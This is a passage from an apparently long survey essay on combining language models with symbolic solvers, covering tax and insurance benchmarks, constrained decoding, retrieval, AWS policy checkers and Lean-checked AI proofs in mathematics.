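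Li and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, and their comparison of five models on the legal questions fits it. Three of the models rarely made the same error in both readings. With two of these, the full system beat the best method without a solver by 9.2 and 5.9 points, and with the third it tied. DeepSeek and Qwen made the same error in both readings more often, and with them the full system did 7.9 points worse than the best method without a solver. A model that checks its own reading against the source may repeat the original misreading, so the check has to come from outside, for example from a different model or a person.

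### What each new field requires

CPUNeSy uses the same overall design for law, medicine and mathematics, but each task needs its own adapter to connect the text to the solver.

| Task | What the adapter needs | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese contract law | Formal rules and a list of permitted basic facts | The model matches the story to the wrong fact |
| Contracts | A schema of possible facts and a check against the source | The check repeats the model's misreading |
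| Medical calculations | Calculators, with the type and unit of each input | The model extracts a plausible but wrong value |
| Mathematics | The dependency graph of a proof library | The model selects the wrong premise, or the graph is incomplete |

The rule base for Chinese contract law has 503 rules and facts from 200 articles, and 110 of its basic predicates require someone to interpret the text. Li and colleagues did not fully record the time spent on formalisation and expert review, so it is unknown how much work a new adapter takes.

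*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), which describes a system for Taiwanese financial regulation, gives a similar list for moving the system to another country. Developers would have to replace the collection of legal texts, the prompts and the dictionary that links clauses to statutes, and redefine parts of the clause parser. They could reuse the solver and the search for minimal corrections, which contain no legal content.

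### Tax law with hand-written rules

Tests on tax law show more clearly what expert rules add. The SARA benchmark consists of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. People translated both the sections and the cases into Prolog by hand. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested three approaches on the 100 cases that ask for an exact amount of tax. Each cell in the table gives the number of right, wrong and declined answers.

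| Model | Model alone | Model writes rules and facts | Hand-written rules, model writes facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

The system declined a case if its program failed to run. Expert rules helped GPT-4.1 greatly, but part of the benefit may have come from five similar, already translated cases that the model also saw. When the models wrote the rules themselves, only o3 got more cases right than it did alone.

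Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what errors would cost. They charged $270 for a declined case, which is what an average American spends on filing. An overestimate costs the excess tax, and a large underestimate costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. GPT-5 with hand-written rules cost $15.78 per case on average, compared with $299.11 for GPT-5 alone. Accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed lowered GPT-4.1's cost from $247.99 to $40.08 but raised GPT-5's to $29.28. For GPT-5, the five extra declined cases account for the whole increase, since the three wrong answers it avoided had cost almost nothing.

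SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have memorized it. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in the rules and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's accuracy without a solver fell from 98% to 73%, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because many of the new questions contain false statements in which the amount is only 1–5% away from the correct one. On questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, GPT-5 did better alone (90%) than with Prolog (81%).

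This is a limited test of transfer to a new law, because the solver received the changed rules already written in Prolog. The model only had to translate the cases, and the vocabulary for doing so hadn't changed.

A system also has to recognise when a case has no reliable answer. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into SARA cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. Four models that were accurate on ordinary cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones. When asked only to check the facts, the same models detected 75–83% of the contradictions. Adding this check to all six models tested made them decline 70–83% of contradictory cases and lowered their accuracy on ordinary ones by at most 5.1 points. The study used no solver, so a system doesn't need a symbolic component to become more reliable by answering fewer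 cases.

### Can language models write the rules?

If language models could write reliable rules, extending these methods to a new field would take much less work. The best evidence that they can comes from tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines, with one function for each line of a form. They then used worked tax returns to find the functions that gave wrong values, and the model rewrote them.

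GPT-6 alone completed 38% of the 2025 test returns without a mistake, or 66% with web search. The program it wrote in a single pass completed 95% correctly, and 100% after repairs. For the 2024 forms, the first version completed all 51 test returns correctly. Judging by the 2025 percentages, the programs were probably tested on 40 returns and the models alone on 50, so that comparison is approximate, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. By comparison, the US government's Direct File system for tax returns cost $16 million and took more than two years to build.

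Weaker models still needed help. Claude Opus 5.5's first program completed 52.5% of the 2025 returns, and general debugging with the worked returns raised this to 95%. The worked returns came from OpenTaxSolver, a tax program with about 16,000 lines of human-written code. A field without such a program would need experts to prepare worked examples.

A program that passes the test tax returns may still be wrong, because the returns exercised only about 73% of its branches. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found errors in six. In the remaining case, the reference was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

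Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because they are also unusually easy to formalise, since officials have already turned the law into instructions for ordinary taxpayers. GPT-6 may also be better than GPT-5 at writing rules from statutes, but the researchers didn't test this. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites work on the EU's data protection law in which most failures came from choosing the wrong level of abstraction, not from faulty logic. A worked example can reveal such a mistake only if it depends on the distinction missing from the rules.

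### Insurance and clinical guidelines

In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) tested model-written rules on health insurance. Their system helps human reviewers decide whether a plan covers a medical procedure. A trained network finds the relevant clauses, GPT-4.1 turns them into rules, and a rule engine applies the rules. The test covered 814 procedures under each of seven plans that the network had not seen.

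| Method | Text it received | Accuracy (%) | Cost for 11,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Whole plan | 82 | $38,720 |
| Rules | Clauses from an untrained network | 85 | $22 |
| Rules | Clauses from the trained network | 87 | $22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Clauses from the trained network | 92 | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini | Clauses from the trained network | 94 | $4,840 |

The rules were more accurate than GPT-4.1 when it had to read the whole plan. But when GPT-4.1 was given the same clauses as the rules, it was five points more accurate, so the rules' main advantage is their lower cost. Almost three quarters of the rules' errors occurred because GPT-4.1 had omitted a relevant property of the procedure from a rule, and the rest occurred because no rule applied. The table excludes a one-time cost of about $2,680 to train the network.

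The training also required about 20 certified medical coders to produce 1.84 million labelled pairs of procedures and clauses, but it improved the rules' accuracy by only about two points over the untrained network. Pokharel and colleagues did not report how often the system declined cases, though they recommend sending a case to a person when the network finds no relevant clause. An earlier trial on insurance contracts, *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), used one simplified policy and nine claims, too few to compare methods reliably.

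For clinical guidelines, experts' work has shifted from writing rules to checking them. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 translated British guidelines into answer-set programs, and clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation. The method in *MedGuideX* (2026) discards recommendations that don't fit the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A system built this way loses coverage during conversion, and its accuracy on the remaining rules doesn't measure that loss.

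### Which kind of transfer has been shown

These trials are good evidence that the method transfers between fields. Developers have combined language models with solvers for contracts, taxes, insurance and medical calculations. The same general design worked in each field, though it did not always work better than a language model alone.

The evidence that systems transfer is limited to fairly similar texts. The network for finding insurance clauses worked on new plans, but GPT-4.1 had to write new rules for each plan. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports that a method for translating US state data breach laws performed almost as well on statutes it had not seen, but all the laws covered the same subject. A purely neural system transferred the furthest. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), training a model mainly on Australian criminal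 law improved its results by 16.2 points on questions about US housing law and by 4.3 points on US bar exam questions.

A proper test of transfer would start with a system that works well on one country's contract law. Researchers would then freeze everything, including the language model, the prompts, the procedure for writing rules, the solver and the criteria for declining to answer. They would give the system only the text of another country's law and a set of new cases. *CrossLex* (2026) would suit this test because it matches legal issues across China, Canada and Germany. Changing some numbers and conditions in the laws would reduce the advantage of having memorized them. To test transfer to a more distant field, researchers could give the same system a clinical guideline.

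Researchers would mainly compare the frozen system with the same language model without a solver, given the same text and similar computation. A third system, which experts rebuild for the new law, would show how much accuracy the frozen system loses by not being updated. Researchers would report right, wrong and declined answers for each system. They should take the correct answers from independent experts or official records, because answers derived from a system's own rules would hide mistakes in those rules. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) does this for the legal status of Korean companies under successive versions of the law.

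The frozen system would demonstrate system transfer if it lost little accuracy and coverage in the move. Researchers could credit the symbolic component only if the system also lost less than the language model alone. If the system failed, they could let experts correct it for one hour, then five, then twenty, and record how many hours it needed to match the rebuilt system.

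## Symbolic components in deployed language systems

Most of the systems for contracts, taxes and insurance were research prototypes, but many deployed language systems also contain a symbolic component. These components may block badly formatted output, run code, look up facts, or check finished answers against rules. They usually work alongside an ordinary language model.

### Constrained decoding

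A language model writes one token (a word or word piece) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break a given grammar. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the test exactly. If ω is the text so far and Φ is the requirement, then ω may stand only if

∃ω′ Φ(ωω′),

which means that at least one continuation ω′ would make the whole text satisfy the requirement.

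Suppose the shop that sold Ana her lamp has software that accepts only `{"refund": true}` or `{"refund": false}`. The courier broke the lamp, so the right answer is `true`. The model has written `{"refund":` and is about to choose the next word.

| Next word | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| false | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| true | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| maybe | 0.1 | 0 |

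The mask sets the probabilities of "yes" and "maybe" to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5. The software can then read the answer, whichever word the model picks.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't make the right answer less likely, provided that the grammar permits it and that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Let P be the probability of the right answer without the mask, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. With the mask, the probability becomes

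P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z is larger than 1, so the result is at least P. In the example, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

The example also shows that a mask can fix an answer's format while making the answer wrong, a possibility the proof leaves out. Without the mask, the model's most likely next word is "yes", which a person would accept as the right answer. With the mask, it is "false". Nguyen and colleagues count "yes" as an error because a program can't extract it, which is reasonable if only a program will read the output.

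Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned worse when they had to write their reasoning in JSON, the format in the example. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and attribute the problem mostly to the prompt and the format rather than the mask. In one task, a model reasons freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then writes out the answer. Masking this last step raised accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Some of the gain came from extra information, because the mask also required exactly four letters.

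Where the reasoning took place often mattered more. With masking in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B scored 89.9% when it reasoned freely and 77% when it reasoned inside JSON, although the JSON score varied widely between prompts. Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside JSON. Controlling the reasoning itself is also risky. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of competition problems by 6.6%. For current systems, the safest design is to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer.

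An output can follow the grammar and still be poor. *GrammarRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write well under a grammar, which improved their output by an average of 9.8 points over masking alone across three tasks and three model sizes. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) found that masking helped most with small models and unfamiliar languages, such as Bython, a variant of Python. Even with masking, some programs had syntax errors. One likely reason is that the mask only ensures that a text can be completed, and a model can reach its length limit before completing it.

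The main drawback of constrained decoding is that it is slow, since the system has to work out the permitted tokens at every step. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain generation on school maths problems. A leading masking program, handling 16 texts at once with Bython's complicated grammar, hadn't finished after 24 hours. Better software can remove most of this delay. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) prepares each grammar in advance and then runs almost as fast as unconstrained generation.

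### Code and solver tools

A language model calls a tool by writing a request, such as a short Python program. The surrounding software runs the program and adds its output to the model's input, and the model then continues writing. Constrained decoding can ensure that the software can parse the request, but not that the program solves the right problem.

Whether a tool helps depends on how many steps it replaces. Suppose a model writes a correct program 95% of the time and, without the tool, gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the model alone completes a five-step calculation correctly 95.1% of the time and a six-step calculation 94.1% of the time, so the tool is worth using for calculations of six or more steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes per step, but it probably also writes better programs, so the break-even point could move either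 way.

The best evidence comes from experiments that run the same model with and without a tool. In Li and colleagues' multi-step tests in law and mathematics, the solver accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. They also reran the language model alone at high reasoning effort, with 2.2 to 3.1 times the budget, and reported diminishing returns from the extra reasoning. Extra computation alone is therefore a less likely explanation for the solver's advantage. But the solver had reliable rules, which a deployed assistant lacks when it writes its own program for an unfamiliar question.

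Running generated code also creates a security problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, describes running AI-written code only in an isolated environment because it "can in theory delete all your files". A product that runs code for millions of users needs the same protection and must also limit each program's running time and memory use.

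### Retrieval from knowledge graphs and from plain text

Retrieval gives a model facts that may be missing from its training data or that have changed since it was trained. In plain text retrieval, a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. In knowledge-graph retrieval, the program identifies the entities in the question and follows the links between them.

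The difference matters for a question like "Which river flows through the city where the author of *Ulysses* was born?" A graph can answer it with three links:

*Ulysses* → author → James Joyce

James Joyce → born in → Dublin

Dublin → river → Liffey

A text search may have trouble here, because a passage about the Liffey in Dublin may not mention Joyce or the novel. However, a model that can search repeatedly could look up the author, then the birthplace, then the river. This removes much of the graph's advantage, though it requires more searches.

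A graph also has to contain the right links, and someone has to build it and keep it up to date. Short links can lose important details. If a text states that Ana managed the Rome office until 2024, the link "Ana, manages, Rome office" leaves out the end date and is now false. Plain text keeps the date, but the model has to use it correctly.

Li and colleagues directly compared graph-based retrieval with text search in mathematics, using a graph that records which theorems depend on which others. The task was to find the earlier results needed for a proof. The graph-based method found 89.3% of them in its first 15 suggestions, which only matched BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Dependencies between theorems are cleaner than most everyday facts, so this result gives little reason to expect a graph to beat text search in general. The comparison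 doesn't cover questions like the one about Joyce, where a graph should have its clearest advantage.

### Commercial checkers for company policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checker that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a company sets it up and uses it as follows:

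1. The company uploads a document, such as its refund policy. Language models extract logical rules and a list of variables, and a report links each rule to the sentences it came from.
2. Staff review the rules and test them. Generated scenarios show whether the rules are right, and sample questions and answers show whether the system translates ordinary language correctly.
3. When a customer asks a question, a language model translates the question and the chatbot's answer into values for the variables. The checker then tests whether these values fit the rules.
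4. The company's own software receives the findings. It can show the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana, "You returned the lamp within 30 days, so you will get a refund." The policy also requires that the customer did not damage the item. The answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't mention this condition, so the checker can report an unstated assumption. This report is more useful than a plain rejection because the chatbot could then ask Ana how the lamp broke.

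The checker reports problems but doesn't block answers, so the protection depends on what the company's software does with the findings. It also can't check anything the variables leave out. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The checker may accept the claim if no variable records whether a note is genuine. Even when the variables are adequate, a language model translates every question and answer, so the system can make the same kinds of mistake as a solver pipeline.

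The checks also add a delay, work only in US English and can't run while an answer is being written. Source documents can have at most 50,000 characters, and AWS warns that nested conditions may not translate cleanly. These conditions are common in the policies where a checker would be most useful. AWS charges for each check, even if it only reports that the translation was ambiguous.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The figure comes from the vendor, and "up to" makes it a best case. It also doesn't measure how many wrong answers get through, since a checker that approved everything would detect every correct response.

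Watching a symbolic checker in use wouldn't show how much it helps. If a company's chatbot makes few mistakes after the company buys a checker, the reason could be the checker, a newer language model or a tidier company policy. There is rarely a version without the symbolic part for comparison. But because the checker only reports its findings, a company could run a comparison fairly cheaply. It could check every answer, act on the findings in a random half of conversations, and have people grade the answers without knowing which half they came from.

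### Proof assistants in mathematics

Proof assistants are the strongest argument for including a symbolic component in current AI systems. A model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, which checks every step, so whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, with a Lean version. The theorem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

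determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the permanent and the determinant are both sums of products that take one number from every row and column, but only the determinant gives some products a minus sign. The determinant is nevertheless much easier to compute. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

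The two proofs confirm this. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's version shows that a table with n rows requires at least about 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) steps, for some constant c. A polynomial nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n (with logarithms to base 2), which grows more slowly, so the bound eventually overtakes every polynomial. OpenAI's version is slightly weaker because its exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls the theorem the field's most important result of the year, "for now", in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

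On 4 December, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted the proof of this main result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also contain broader results that the Lean theorem does not cover, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

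The papers reach the main result by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. The other uses a method that Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) jokes about the second route: "so maybe it is nonsense! That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?" Morrison invites readers to have their AI systems help write the missing Lean proof. A Lean proof now makes a real difference to how far even an expert in the method can trust an AI-written argument.

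These proofs can be very long. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of that proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that an attempt to check the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and that checking succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

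One reason for the length, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, is that Lean needs every step, including those a human author would skip as obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short proof about randomised algorithms that requires nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. This fails for some small n (for k = 2, when n is 2, 3 or 4). A proof on paper can ignore these cases, but a Lean proof must treat them separately. Proving in Lean that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations in a row is harder still, though this is so obvious that the original write-up didn't mention it. The post was meant to explain why results of this kind often lacked Lean proofs, but OpenAI had already released a Lean proof of one of its main examples before the post appeared.

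Lean also can't check whether a formal theorem is the one its author meant. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) also describes this as a more serious concern than bugs in Lean.

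In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, though readers who see that a paper comes with Lean code may wrongly assume that Lean has checked all of it.

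### Why mathematics suits the pairing

Someone has to check only once that a Lean theorem means what was intended, however long the proof is. That check can still be hard, as with the classification of finite simple groups, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. But a refund checker has to translate every new message, and it could make a mistake each time.

Mathematical statements also don't depend on facts about the world, so Lean can check a proof without outside information. But a solver can't determine from a refund policy alone whether a courier dropped Ana's lamp. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) notes that even informal mathematics gets much of its meaning from the surrounding prose. Ordinary language depends on context even more.

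An exact checker makes an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it writes 100 correct proofs and 9,900 wrong ones. Lean accepts only the correct ones. If a language model judged the proofs instead and wrongly accepted 1% of the bad ones, it would let through 99 wrong proofs along with the 100 correct ones. *Position* (2026) argues for symbolic checkers partly on these grounds. Most questions in ordinary language have no exact checker, so extra attempts produce more candidates without a reliable way to choose among them.

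### Who gets the credit

Marcus and others count tool-using models and AI systems for mathematics as successes of the neurosymbolic approach. Two earlier systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved olympiad problems after many language models had failed, and *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* likewise attributes their success to "the principled use of symbolic representations and proof-checking frameworks". Marra and colleagues also count AlphaProof and more recent systems that work with Lean as neurosymbolic, and write that "neural generation and symbolic reasoning or verification play complementary roles" in them.

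Others reply that the neural model solves the problem and merely uses tools. Reports of the recent proofs often fit this view. Aaronson's ironic title credits "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models, with the Riemann hypothesis. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, relays Anthropic's account that Claude found the proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code, so its model can evidently write research papers that don't depend on a finished formal proof.

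Hamilton and colleagues' definition, under which one component must inform the other, gives a clear answer to whether these systems are neurosymbolic.

| System | What the network passes on | What the symbolic part returns |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The text so far | The permitted next tokens |
| Code and solver tools | A program | The program's output |
| Knowledge-graph retrieval | Entities or a query | Linked facts |
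| Amazon's checks | Translated questions and answers | Findings, which the chatbot may use to rewrite its answer |
| Lean | A formal proof | Acceptance, or errors that the model can correct |

All five systems meet the definition. The weakest case is a model that finishes a proof on its own and sends it to Lean once. Nothing Lean returns affects the model, but information still passes from the network to the symbolic part. A definition this broad also covers a chatbot with a calculator, so meeting it doesn't show that the symbolic part contributes much to a system's performance.

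The language model seems to deserve most of the credit for finding the proof of VP ≠ VNP, since there would be no proof to check without it. There might still be a proof without Lean, but mathematicians would have to spend months checking it before they could rely on it, so most of the confidence people can have in the proof appears to come from Lean.

This may underestimate how much Lean contributed to the discovery. Developers also use proof checkers in training, so a model that writes a proof without Lean may have learned how partly from Lean's corrections. Measuring that contribution would require training a second model in the same way but without any formal feedback. The experiment would be expensive and would have to take place inside one of the companies.
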